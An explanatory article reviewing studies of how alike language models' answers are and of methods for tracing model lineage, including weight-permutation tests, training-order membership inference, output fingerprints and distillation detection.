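Labelling the answers gives a clearer result for the study's most famous example. Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time formed two clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and labelled everything each answer compared time to. "River" appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and "weaver" in 13.6%. In 2,150 of the original answers, the figures were 90.2% and 3.3%. Neither set had much of a second cluster, but agreement on the first was very strong.

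How broadly the labels are defined matters little when one label covers so many answers. Some models gave several metaphors in one answer, which inflates the count of rarer ones. Among the 617 answers with only one metaphor, the share labeled "river" rose to 85.1%. A second reader that had not seen the labels checked 100 of the new answers and agreed every time about whether a river was present, although that reader was also a language model.

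Time is an unusually favourable example, however. Schaeffer and colleagues chose 12 topics before collecting any answers, and had Claude Fable 5 assign one main idea to each answer in a sample. The most common idea accounted for 68% of the answers about time, but less than 30% of those about each of six other topics, including food, hope and nature.

Neither study compared the models with people. People have described time as a river since antiquity, so a group of human writers might favour the metaphor too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small crowdsourced pilot to find out, but they did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

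### The one-word survey

Parikh avoided embeddings by asking 105 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts, eight times each. All but one of the prompts named a category, as in "Name a tree." For 28 of the prompts, one answer made up at least 80% of responses. "Sahara" made up 99% of the answers for deserts, and "oak" and "hammer" each made up 95% in their categories. For the median prompt, the most common answer made up 58%. Answers were least concentrated for virtues, where the most common, "honesty", made up 23%. Small or unusual models do not explain the pattern, because answers from the 87 models from major laboratories were slightly more concentrated than those from the whole panel.

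To score an individual model, Parikh measured how surprising its answers are given everyone else's. The surprisal of an answer a is

s(a) = −log₂ [(n(a) + 1) / (N + V)],

where n(a) is the number of times the other models gave that answer, N is the total number of answers they gave, and V is the number of different answers in the category, including any from the model being scored. Adding 1 prevents an answer that no other model gave from having infinite surprisal. A model's score is the average over all its answers, measured in bits. One extra bit means that the other models were half as likely to give those answers.

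In an invented example, the other models give 780 answers to "Name a cheese", including 599 for cheddar and 49 for gouda, and V is 20. Cheddar has a surprisal of −log₂((599 + 1)/(780 + 20)), or 0.4 bits, and gouda has −log₂(50/800), or 4 bits. Halloumi, which no other model named, has −log₂(1/800), or 9.6 bits. A model that answers cheddar six times, gouda once and halloumi once averages 2.0 bits on this question.

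The scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4, and most of the large companies' assistants scored near the lower end.

Models that avoided the favourite often chose the same alternative. "Mustard" made up 91% of the condiment answers other than "ketchup", and "Tesla" made up 95% of the inventor answers other than "Edison". Models also gave similar answers when asked for something unusual. When an earlier panel of 44 models had to name an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were "durian" and 34% were "rambutan". A single memorised phrase could explain agreement on one favourite, but shared second choices suggest the models have learned similar rankings of the whole category. Those rankings could still come from the same documents or the same teacher model.

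### What the word-frequency test rules out

One simple explanation is that models give common words because those words are common in their training data. Parikh tested this by taking every answer the models gave in a category and looking up how often each word occurs in general text. If models chose among these answers in proportion to word frequency, the favourite answer would average a 12% share, but it actually averaged 63%.

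This rules out the idea that models simply sample words at the rate they occur in text. By itself, it does not rule out an exaggerated preference for common words, since a model that always picked the most common candidate would give it 100% of its answers. But the models' favourite was the most common candidate in only 14 of the 96 categories. For example, "potato" is more common in text than "carrot", yet "carrot" received 92% of the 828 answers for vegetables and "potato" received four. Within a category, more common words still tended to receive more answers, with an average correlation of 0.30, so frequency has some influence.

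The test does not rule out training data as the cause. A word's overall frequency includes every mention of potatoes in recipes and farming reports, but a language model learns which words follow a given context. If worksheets and quizzes usually give a carrot as the example of a vegetable, models trained on those pages could all learn to answer "carrot", even though "potato" is more common overall. Later training could turn a modest preference into a near-certain answer. The agreement might also come from a small set of pages that many developers collected, or from fine-tuning examples written by the same teacher model. Testing these explanations would require counting answers in the relevant contexts, or removing the suspected texts and retraining the models.

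Some evidence suggests that the preferences form before fine-tuning. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B already ranked the panel's favourite first among about six leading candidates in 68% of categories, though supervised fine-tuning raised the share of the model's answers that matched the favourites from 23% to 54%. This fits the fine-tuning experiments on metaphors by Fortier and colleagues.

### Comparing models with people

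Comparing models with people shows how much agreement the question itself produces. Parikh used a 2004 survey by Van Overschelde, Rawson and Dunlosky, in which American undergraduates listed members of various categories, and took the first item on each list. Twenty categories matched the models' prompts. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students', and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. "Oak" was the first tree listed by 31% of students and made up 95% of the models' answers. The models also rarely gave the students' second choices. For example, 14% of students listed "orange" as their first fruit, but the models gave it in three of 828 answers.

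The comparison is imperfect because the students wrote lists and the models gave one answer. Small changes in wording can also change the answers a lot. "Diamond" was 30% of answers when models were asked to name a gemstone and 88% when they were asked for a precious stone. Parikh therefore repeated six categories with the survey's exact wording, using the smaller panel of 44 models.

Part of the gap might arise because training concentrates each model on its most likely answer. If every model had learned the exact distribution of the students' answers and always gave the most common one, the models would agree perfectly and have the same favourites as the students. But when Parikh counted one vote per model in the 14 categories with full human data, the models and students had the same favourite in only five. Exaggerating these students' preferences can't explain the other nine. The text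 the models learned from may differ from what undergraduates think of first.

People also share influences, so they don't provide a baseline of complete independence. When asked for a country, 66% of the students named the United States, where they all lived. Models named it twice in 820 answers. If models agree more than people do, the question alone probably doesn't explain the agreement. But models that agree only as much as people do could still have learned their answers from the same documents.

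*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* compared models' longer answers with human answers to the same 390 prompts, which came from a public collection written by volunteers. The average cosine similarity was 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people. However, the models wrote about four times as much as the people, 2,337 characters against 585. The researchers checked whether length or the choice of embedding model could explain their results, but only for repeated answers from a single model, so length could still account for some of the gap between models and people.

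### Choosing what to compare

In that study, one model's repeated answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.857. The gap between this and the 0.657 for different people is not good evidence that models are much more alike than humans, because the first figure describes a single source and the second describes several. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) criticises earlier work for this mismatch, pointing to a study that compared one model's consistency over two runs with agreement between two people. Different models should be compared with different people, on the same prompts and with the same measure.

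The repeated answers are still useful as an upper reference point. Answers from two different models had a similarity score of 0.750, lower than the score for two answers from one model, so switching models added variety. The score was roughly halfway between the scores for answers from different people and for repeated answers from one model.

Comparisons also need several answers from each model. As with CAPA, two models with identical preferences will often differ if each answers only once. With eight answers from each, a researcher can begin to see that their preferences are the same.

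Repeated answers also distinguish a model with different preferences from one whose answers vary a lot. WizardLM-2 had a high surprisal of 3.04 bits under normal sampling, but when Parikh requested the most probable answer each time, its score fell to 0.94, the lowest in the panel. Claude Fable 5 differed more consistently, naming gouda as its cheese all eight times. Settings can also affect agreement. Among 25 models with optional reasoning, the average surprisal was 2.10 bits with reasoning turned off and 1.54 with the normal settings, although the training was the same.

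Related models in Parikh's survey shared rare answers more often than expected, which may be evidence of descent. Comparing only models from different companies removes the most obvious cases of shared weights. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) used this restriction to study 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On a test asking for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance between companies' models (1 minus cosine similarity) fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the 100 prompts from the Artificial Hivemind study, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

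Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't account for distillation or shared training data between companies. They also took only one answer per prompt and did not control for length, so some of the decline could reflect newer models adopting a similar format. Parikh's study used one-word answers, which format can't affect, and found a less consistent trend. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional over successive releases, while several of the newest Claude models were less conventional than earlier ones. Parikh found no clear overall trend across six major developers when comparing small and large models separately.

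## Testing whether models share weights

When a developer builds one model by continuing to train another, the new model starts with the old one's knowledge and mistakes. If the two later give the same answer, their answers should count as one piece of evidence, because the second largely repeats the first. A model that a company fine-tunes from Llama 3.1 is also still affected by every document Meta used, so tests for copied answers or shared documents are hard to interpret until someone has established which models were built from which.

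### Documents and files

The easiest evidence to get is what developers publish. A model card, the description released with a model, may name the parent model, though some cards leave it out. The configuration file lists the number of layers, their width and the vocabulary size. The tokenizer splits text into tokens, the pieces a model reads. Matching configuration and tokenizer files are a reason to look further, but they don't establish descent. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) lists six models that developers trained from scratch using the same 7B Llama architecture.

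Leftover text in these files can be more specific evidence. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) reproduces the formatting that Qwen2.5's tokenizer adds to a conversation. Unless the developer supplies other instructions, the tokenizer inserts a message telling the model that it is Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. A product that still sends this message probably contains Qwen's tokenizer files, although its weights could come from somewhere else.

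A model's files can also suggest the wrong parent. DeepSeek built R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised for mathematics, as Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) point out in *TokenPrint*. But the model's tokenizer and size suggest that it descends from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B.

Sometimes the documentation is wrong. Pythia is a family of open models that researchers often use to study how training works. One of them, pythia-2.8b-deduped, is supposed to have been trained on a version of the training text with duplicates removed. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents strong evidence that its developers trained it on the version with duplicates.

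### Comparing the weights

When both sets of weights are public, Zhu and colleagues can test whether two models began from separate random weights. Their method relies on the fact that the numbering of a network's internal units is arbitrary. Each layer of a Llama-style model contains a block that turns an input x into

D(σ(Gx) ⊙ (Ux)),

where G, U and D are tables of weights, σ is a fixed function applied to each number, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each of the block's thousands of hidden units corresponds to one row of G, one row of U and one column of D. Renumbering the units, by moving those rows and columns together, leaves the output unchanged.

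There is no reason to expect unit 17 in one model to resemble unit 17 in a model that started from different random weights, even if both models were trained on the same data. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but does not renumber them, so unit 17 in a fine-tuned model usually still resembles unit 17 in the original model.

The simplest version of the test measures how similar two models' weights are, repeats the measurement after each of 99 random shuffles of one model's units, and ranks the original score among the resulting 100. If the original score is the highest, the p-value is 0.01, meaning that models with independent starting weights would produce this result 1% of the time. The p-value is exact regardless of what text the models were trained on.

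Smaller p-values would take far more shuffles, so Zhu and colleagues also use a shortcut. They pair each unit in one model with its closest counterpart in the other, and check whether the pairing preserves the numbering. If a layer has h units and unit i is paired with unit π(i), the rank correlation is

r = 1 − 6 Σ (π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1)).

In an invented layer of five units, r is 0.9 if units 1 to 5 match units 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5, in that order, and −0.3 if they match units 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2. Five units could line up by chance, but not thousands in each of 32 layers. The researchers combine the layers' p-values into one.

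They tried this on 21 models with the 7B Llama architecture, which form 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had p-values below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest number their software could represent. The related models included Llemma, a mathematics model whose developers had continued training from Llama 2 for another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. When the researchers compared Llama 2 with four unrelated models, the p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.88.

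Comparing outputs did much worse on the same models. Code Llama descends from Llama 2, yet its next-word probabilities were further from Llama 2's than those of two models trained separately.

For a stricter check, Zhu and colleagues trained two OLMo models on the same data in different orders, from different starting weights. They applied four versions of the test at four points in training. One of the 16 p-values fell below 0.05, about what chance would produce. Training stopped at 18 billion tokens, a small fraction of a normal run, but the mathematics gives no reason to expect false alarms later.

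The p-values are exact only if training treats all hidden units alike, as standard methods do. A method that set each unit's learning rate based on its number would break this assumption. Only one of the two models has to satisfy it, so developers can test their own model against another without knowing how the other was trained. However, someone can hide a model's origin from the test by renumbering its hidden units after fine-tuning.

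Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version, which doesn't give exact p-values. It pairs the units twice, once using G and once using U, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Renumbering changes both pairings in the same way, so it doesn't hide the relationship. The researchers retrained one block of a Llama 2 relative from scratch, in a separate trial for each of the 32 blocks, and this version still detected the relationship. It also works when the architectures differ. Meta has reported that it made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning (removing parts of) Llama 3.1 8B, and the test identified which layers Meta probably kept.

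A positive result doesn't show which model came first, or whether both descend from a third. Copying is still possible after a negative result, because the test counts a student model as independent if it was trained from new random weights on a teacher's outputs.

Zhu and colleagues compared Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, with Llama 2 70B and found a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. When they compared Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same architecture, the p-value was 0.57. The weights alone show that Miqu and Llama 2 are related, but not which was trained from the other. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, acknowledged in 2024 that the company had trained Miqu from Llama 2.

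### Traces of the training order

Many companies offer their models only through an interface that returns text and sometimes probabilities. Kuditipudi and colleagues developed a test for these models that also gives exact p-values. A model memorizes text seen late in training slightly better than text seen earlier, and fine-tuning preserves this pattern. If a developer shuffled its training data at random, a model with no connection to that training run should show no trace of the shuffled order, even if it was trained on the same documents.

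The test takes a sample of the first model's training passages and asks how probable the suspect model finds each one. It then calculates the rank correlation between

log [p_suspect(x) / p_reference(x)]

and the position of passage x in the original training run. The reference model is one known to be independent, and dividing by its probability removes the effect of some passages being easier to predict than others. This step makes a large difference. With 20 million tokens from one Pythia model's training data, the p-value was 0.21 without a reference model and 8 × 10⁻²⁰ with a Pythia model trained on nearly the same text in a different order.

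The correlations are only between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. With a correlation of 0.01, a sample of 10,000 passages gives a p-value of about 0.16, which is too high to count as evidence. A million passages give a p-value of about 10⁻²³.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo, and the p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six. Three of the weakest results came from small models that fine-tuning had made much worse at predicting ordinary text. Six unrelated models all had p-values above 0.1. One OLMo model had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens after its first pass through the data, and the order of that first pass was still detectable, with a p-value below 10⁻⁴.

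The test works even if the suspect model's interface doesn't give probabilities, because researchers can estimate them by sampling answers. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that a test on GPT-4.1 mini costs about $179 at May 2025 prices. The greater obstacle is that the tester must know the order of the first model's training data. OpenAI knows this for its own models, so it could test a rival's product, but an outsider can't compare two closed models unless one of the developers discloses at least part of its training order, such as the sequence of Wikipedia articles.

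A small p-value also does not quite prove that the models share weights. It shows that the suspect model depends in some way on the first model's training run, and a student trained on the first model's outputs would depend on it too. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that text written by a model carries faint traces of its training order, though detecting them in text alone required several hundred thousand tokens or partly retraining the model. The related models in their main test were all fine-tuned versions or averages of fine-tuned versions, so it is unclear how often a student would produce a small p-value.

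### Fingerprints from outputs

Outsiders usually have to rely on fingerprints, measurable traits that a model's descendants keep and unrelated models lack. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) borrows its approach from population genetics. It treats a prompt as a gene and the different ways of continuing it as variants of that gene. Two models are close relatives if they produce the same variants at similar rates. Family trees based on these similarities, covering 111 open and 45 closed models, reproduced known relationships reasonably well.

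But a tree-building program will draw a tree for any set of models, even unrelated ones. As Wu and colleagues argue, the tree shows which models cluster together but not how much similarity to expect from a shared parent, shared data or equal skill. They tried to measure those expected levels of similarity using 32 open models whose relationships are documented.

Their method, TokenPrint, gives each model 250 unfinished sentences, such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is", and records the 20 tokens the model ranks as most likely to come next. For each sentence, the overlap between two models is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists with ten tokens in common contain 30 different tokens, so their overlap is 0.33. Some tokens are likely after almost any sentence, so the researchers subtract the average overlap between lists for different sentences.

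| How the two models are related | Overlap | After correction | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same data but with separate weights | 0.48 | 0.35 | 3 |
| A fine-tuned model and its parent | 0.39 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Two sizes from one family | 0.38 | 0.28 | 36 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 0.37 | 0.25 | 30 |
| Not known to be related | 0.22 | 0.17 | 418 |

The models in the top row are Pythia models of different sizes, which learned from the same text but share no weights. They resemble each other more than the fine-tuned models in the second row resemble their parents. However, the second row averages only three pairs, with widely varying scores of 0.57, 0.31 and 0.29. In all three, DeepSeek had trained the parent heavily on outputs from DeepSeek's own model. Lighter changes preserve far more of the fingerprint. For example, the base and assistant versions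 of Qwen2.5 32B had an overlap of 0.81. A very high score therefore suggests shared weights, but a score of 0.4 could come from either shared weights or shared training data.

Pythia models also share a tokenizer and a training recipe, which might explain part of their similarity. Wu and colleagues compared them with models that another company, Cerebras, trained on the same text collection with a different tokenizer and recipe. The corrected overlap, measured from the models' final outputs, was 0.35, compared with 0.15 for unrelated models. Shared documents are the most likely reason for the higher overlap.

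Researchers often measure how well a fingerprint works by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen related pair of models scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. For telling whether two models belong to the same family, TokenPrint had an AUC of 0.86 using a layer near the end of the network and 0.90 using the final output. On the 26 models for which Wu and colleagues could also calculate a PhyloLM-based measure, TokenPrint scored 0.94 and the PhyloLM-based measure scored 0.77.

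Finding the exact parent is harder. Wu and colleagues ranked 33 candidate parents for each of five DeepSeek models whose parents were known. The true parent was always in the top two, but it ranked first only for the mathematics model that the files had misidentified. When the researchers removed the true parent from the list, another model from the same developer ranked first in all five cases. The closest match may therefore be a relative of the parent, and the real parent may not be on the list.

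### Why rare mistakes are better evidence

Scholars who work out how scribes copied a manuscript look for unusual errors that several copies share, since two scribes could easily make a common error separately. Zhang and colleagues named their method Stemma after the family trees that these scholars draw. By the law of likelihood, odd mistakes that two models share are much stronger evidence of descent than shared correct answers, which are only weak evidence.

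Stemma starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and keeps those that the source model gets wrong. It drops a question if reordering the options changes the source's wrong answer, or if an unrelated model tends to make the same mistake. It then chooses 40 of the remaining questions on which the source prefers its wrong answer by a wide margin and the unrelated model rarely agrees. The suspect model answers each question with the options in four different orders, and its score is the share of the 160 answers that match the source's mistakes.

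Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effect of this selection with Qwen2.5-7B. On 40 random questions, its assistant version gave the same answer as Qwen2.5-7B 32 times, and an unrelated model, Qwen3-1.7B, did so 21 times. The assistant version was therefore about 1.5 times as likely to match. On 40 questions that Stemma chose, the counts were 39 and 10, a ratio of 3.9.

The full test covered 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, and 98 of the pairs were related. Stemma reached an AUC of 0.967 and detected 87.8% of related pairs at a threshold that wrongly flagged at most 1% of unrelated ones. With random questions, the AUC was 0.751 and the detection rate was 14.3%. Restricting the questions to the source's mistakes raised detection to 43.9%, removing unstable and common mistakes raised it to 67.4%, and the final ranking raised it to 87.8%.

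A detection rate of 87.8% with 1% false alarms corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 88. That is strong evidence, but someone who starts with odds of 1 to 300 that two models are related should end up with odds of only about 3 to 10. The 1% is a rough estimate, because it allows for only six false alarms among 672 unrelated pairs. Stemma also needs the source model's probabilities to choose its questions, so it suits a developer checking for copies of its own model better than an outsider comparing two closed models.

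### An unexplained match

Shared mistakes can raise the question of whether two models are related, even when nobody has selected those mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' leaderboard data, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 had 99.87% error agreement. Both models missed about 22% of the 14,042 questions, or roughly 3,100, so they gave different wrong answers on only about four. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

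Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B, whose relationship is documented, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong. They differed on the other 3%, about 23 times the rate for the Google and Writer models. Distillation alone is therefore unlikely to explain the Google and Writer models' agreement, since the student would have to match its teacher far more closely than the two Llama models match each other. One company might have been serving the other's model under licence, or the leaderboard might have recorded one model's answers under both names.

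Asking both models the same questions again, with the options reordered, could expose a recording error. If their answers still matched, comparing the weights would be the most direct way to explain the match, but both companies would have to cooperate.

### Where the tests fail

A fingerprint test can give false alarms if the unrelated models used to calibrate it don't share training data with the source model. Kuditipudi and colleagues showed this with Model Provenance Testing, which counts how often two models choose the same next token. They applied it to pythia-1.4b and pythia-1.4b-deduped, which come from separate training runs on nearly the same text. The two matched on 80% of tokens, more than the 77% for pythia-1.4b and one of its fine-tuned versions. The calibration models, from other developers, matched pythia-1.4b on only 49% to 65%. Compared with that baseline, the 80% match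 gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁵, falsely indicating that the two models share weights.

Stemma's benchmark includes some harder comparisons, between three generations and sizes of Qwen that Alibaba trained separately. These account for 96 of the 672 unrelated pairs. Most of the others are models from different developers, so the overall false-alarm rate may be too low for two models trained on much the same documents.

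Wu and colleagues argue that no test based only on outputs can fully solve this problem. If inheriting weights and training on the same documents can lead to the same outputs, no calculation on those outputs can show which one happened. GPT-2 and OPT, which different companies trained on overlapping web text, had a TokenPrint overlap of 0.40, almost the same as the average for fine-tuned models and their parents.

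Heavy later training causes the opposite error, a missed relationship. DeepSeek's version of Llama 3.1 8B had an overlap of only 0.29 with the model it came from, not far above the 0.22 average for unrelated pairs. The weight tests still detected Llemma's relationship to its base model, so they are the better choice for heavily retrained models when the weights are available.

A merged model combines the weights of several others, so a yes-or-no test of whether two models are related doesn't suit it well. Stemma's benchmark includes a merged model in each of its seven families, but Zhang and colleagues don't report a separate error rate for these models. When weights are open, researchers can test each part of a model separately. Zhu and colleagues did this for StripedHyena-Nous-7B, a hybrid model that takes some of its layers from Mistral 7B, and found signs of sharing in particular components.

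Differences in prompt format can also hide a relationship between models. Base models take plain text, while assistants take a chat template that wraps markers and instructions around the user's message. Zhang and colleagues built fingerprints from base models using plain text, then queried most suspect models through chat templates. Under these conditions, Model Provenance Testing had an AUC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 0.99 when they used plain text throughout. Stemma scored about 0.96 under both conditions because a choice between fixed options depends less on wording.

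Results can also change when other researchers repeat a test. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for prompts that make a base model slightly prefer one of two random words, then checked whether suspect models shared the preference. They reported high detection rates and almost no false alarms on about 700 variants of five base models. Zhang and colleagues got an AUC of only 0.52 with the same method, but they had cut the number of word pairs to a third and the search steps to a fifth to save computing time, so the comparison may be unfair to the original method.

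Wu and colleagues also tested whether they could detect a teacher model's influence on students that did not share its weights. They sampled DeepSeek-V3's answers through its interface and compared them with those of 13 smaller models, four of which DeepSeek had trained on outputs from its R1 model. The four students did not differ significantly from the other models made by Chinese laboratories in how closely they matched DeepSeek-V3 (p = 0.13). Their most common first token matched DeepSeek-V3's on 77% to 85% of prompts, compared with 83% to 86% for three Qwen models and InternLM, which were not DeepSeek students.

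With only 13 models, this test could easily have missed a real effect, and one comparison hints that there is one. The student built on Llama 3.1 8B matched DeepSeek-V3 on 79% of prompts, while Llama 3.1 8B itself matched DeepSeek-V3 on 69%. Because the student and Llama 3.1 8B have the same ancestor, the ten-point difference must come from later training, but we can't tell from a single pair how much of it is due to the teacher.

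## Testing whether one model learned from another's outputs

Tests for shared weights can miss distillation, because a student model may learn its teacher's mistakes and preferences without inheriting any of its weights. If it has, the student's agreement with the teacher adds little evidence that their shared answer is correct.

### How outputs reach other models

In deliberate distillation, a developer chooses a teacher model and collects its answers for training. DeepSeek did this openly when it used its R1 model to train smaller models based on Qwen and Llama. Other developers download a dataset that someone else generated with the teacher, and their competitors may download the same one. Developers also collect model-written text by accident when they gather web pages that people wrote with an AI assistant's help.

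In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) looked for published datasets and other declared links between models. They built an AI agent that reads a model's technical reports, dataset descriptions and code, then does the same for every model and dataset named there. Starting from four unusually well-documented releases (Olmo 3, Nemotron 3 Super, DR Tulu and SmolLM3), they verified 1,654 dependencies. Of these, 28 involved inherited weights and 350 involved work on the training data, such as generating, filtering or rewriting it. For each release, 75% to 82% of the dependencies came from outside the releasing organisation.

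Some of these links are hard to find. DR Tulu's main paper credits OpenAI models with generating its training data, but some of the data came through a tool that uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. A model can also influence another's training data without writing any of it. Llama 3 70B rated web pages for educational value, and a smaller program trained on those ratings selected mathematics pages for SmolLM3.

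The same few models also do this work for many developers. Qwen3-32B judged some of Olmo 3's answers during reinforcement learning, and Nvidia built the reward model for Nemotron 3 Super on a larger Qwen3 model. Alibaba's models therefore influenced which answers both Olmo and Nemotron learned to give, even though the two come from separate American organisations. There are probably more links than the agent found, because it could find only those that developers had disclosed.

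Web text is harder to trace because it comes with no dataset description and usually no record of which model wrote it. It also mixes the output of many models with human writing, so training on it would probably make a new model resemble recent assistants in general more than any one of them.

### Agreement through a common teacher

Two models trained on the same teacher model's outputs can agree even if neither has seen the other's outputs. Suppose the teacher gives an odd wrong answer and each student has a 30% chance of repeating it. Both will repeat it 9% of the time. Two models with no link to the teacher, each with a 1% chance of making the same mistake, would both make it 0.01% of the time.

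*Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) describes ATLAS, a method that attributes a text to the model family most likely to have written it. The researchers tested it on text from two students of a GPT model, one built on Qwen3-8B and the other on Llama 3.1 8B. ATLAS attributed both students' text to GPT despite their different base models.

An investigator who compared only the two students might conclude that one had copied the other, so it would help to include the teacher. If student C learned from student B, C should repeat some mistakes that B makes and the teacher doesn't. If both learned only from the teacher, C should repeat those mistakes about as often as an unrelated model does. This check works only if the investigator has guessed the right teacher.

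### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Wu and colleagues could not distinguish DeepSeek's students from other Chinese models by comparing the finished models' outputs. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026), Rawat, Chen and colleagues instead compare a suspected student with an earlier model from the same line. This largely cancels out what the two models share, such as pretraining documents, and leaves the effect of the later training.

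The tester first gives the same public questions to several candidate teachers and collects their answers. Rawat and colleagues used two sets of mathematics and reasoning questions and cut every answer to 2,048 tokens so that its length would not reveal which teacher wrote it.

The tester then measures how well the suspected student S predicts each answer. The measure is the loss, ℓ, which is the average of −log(probability) over the answer's tokens. A low loss means the text was easy to predict. The tester repeats this with the earlier version R, which serves as the reference model. For an answer y to question x, the score is

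f = ℓ_R(x, y) − ℓ_S(x, y).

A high score means the answer was easier to predict for the later version than for the earlier one. Here is an invented example with average scores for three candidates.

| Candidate teacher | Loss under the earlier version | Loss under the student | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| C | 1.20 | 1.12 | 0.08 |

The student predicts B's answers best, but the earlier version predicted them almost as well. The student improved most at predicting A's answers. It gives their tokens a probability about 22% higher than the earlier version did (e^0.20 ≈ 1.22), so A is the most likely teacher of the three.

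One candidate will always come first, even if none of them was the teacher. The tester therefore checks whether the margin between the top two, here 0.12, exceeds a threshold set using students whose teachers are known. Suppose the threshold is 0.067, there are 200 questions, and the difference between A's and C's scores has a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error is 0.3/√200, or 0.021, so the margin is 2.5 standard errors above the threshold. The p-value is about 0.007, or 0.013 after doubling to allow for having picked the best of three candidates. Rawat and colleagues conclude that distillation took place only if the corrected p-value is below 0.05 on both sets of questions and both point to the same teacher.

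### Naming the teacher is easier than showing there was one

To test the method, Rawat and colleagues fine-tuned four small models, each time on about 1,000 answers from one of three teachers. They kept the 19 students that had improved. The method identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19, while using the student's loss alone identified it for only two.

In a separate run with one small model, the right teacher ranked first after 32 training examples, whichever of the three teachers had written them. But the student was fine-tuned on nothing else, and a few dozen answers mixed into millions of other examples might leave no detectable trace.

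The method also worked on seven public models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, picking R1 out of ten candidates every time. But it needed R1's reasoning, the working-out R1 writes before its answer. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, the method identified R1 for none of the seven. In the finer-grained comparisons, R1 came first 0.5% of the time, below the 10% expected from guessing, so leaving out the reasoning seems to have pushed the method towards the wrong candidates. This is a serious limitation, because OpenAI and Google show users only summaries of their models' reasoning.

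The choice of earlier version as the reference can matter just as much. For students built on the assistant version of Llama 3.2 3B, the method always recognised GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher when the reference was also an assistant model, but never when it was a base model. Unusual instructions to the teacher can also make the link harder to detect. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote its answers in a special format unknown to the tester, the method identified it as the teacher for two of four students. First showing the candidates a few of the student's own answers raised this to three.

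Deciding whether any candidate was the teacher proved much harder than ranking them. The researchers tested each of the 19 students twice, once with its true teacher among the candidates and once without, so always giving the same verdict would be right half the time. The verdict was right in 82.9% of cases when they set the threshold using other students of the same teachers, but in only 60.5% when the teacher was new.

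The size of the margin depends heavily on the teacher. Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out long reasoning, ranked first for all seven of its students, but its margin was large enough to count as distillation for only one. A threshold low enough to detect Llama's students produces false alarms with other teachers. With new teachers, the full test identified the wrong teacher for five of the 19 students when the true teacher was not among the candidates. An investigator studying a closed model usually has no known students of the suspected teacher to use in setting the threshold.

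*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) presents SCOUT, a method that uses only text the student and the candidate teachers write now, so it doesn't need the earlier version or the probabilities. SCOUT identified the documented teacher for every model tested, including models that other groups had trained further after distillation. But every model was either distilled from DeepSeek-R1 or built on one that was, so the results don't show how well SCOUT would work with other teachers.

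### A character signature and three open cases

Rawat and colleagues also noticed that OpenAI's o1 and o3 models use unusually many characters outside ASCII, the basic set of 128 letters, digits and symbols. To see whether a student has picked up this habit, they run the reference-based test on two versions of o1's answers, one with the original characters and one with each non-ASCII character replaced by a code. If the student learned from o1, replacing the characters should make the text harder to predict.

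The gap in loss was between 0.057 and 0.073 for four student models the researchers had trained on o1's answers. It was close to zero for most of the nine models they did not expect to have learned from o1 or o3, but reached 0.037 for one version of Google's Gemma 3. The researchers regard the signature as a cue that needs support from other evidence.

The researchers then ran the reference-based test on three models whose teachers, if any, are unknown, and also checked two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, for the character signature. They describe the results as preliminary because real models may have several teachers and the candidates may have learned from one another. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, whose models are among those being studied, so it would be useful for an unconnected group to replicate the work.

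The clearest result concerns Alibaba's QwQ-32B, released in March 2025. Its preview version, released in November 2024, provides a close reference for comparison. DeepSeek released R1 between the two, in January 2025. R1 ranked first among the candidate teachers by a wide margin on both sets of questions. The timing and ranking are consistent with Alibaba having trained QwQ-32B on R1's outputs, although the teacher could also have been a similar model that was not among the candidates.

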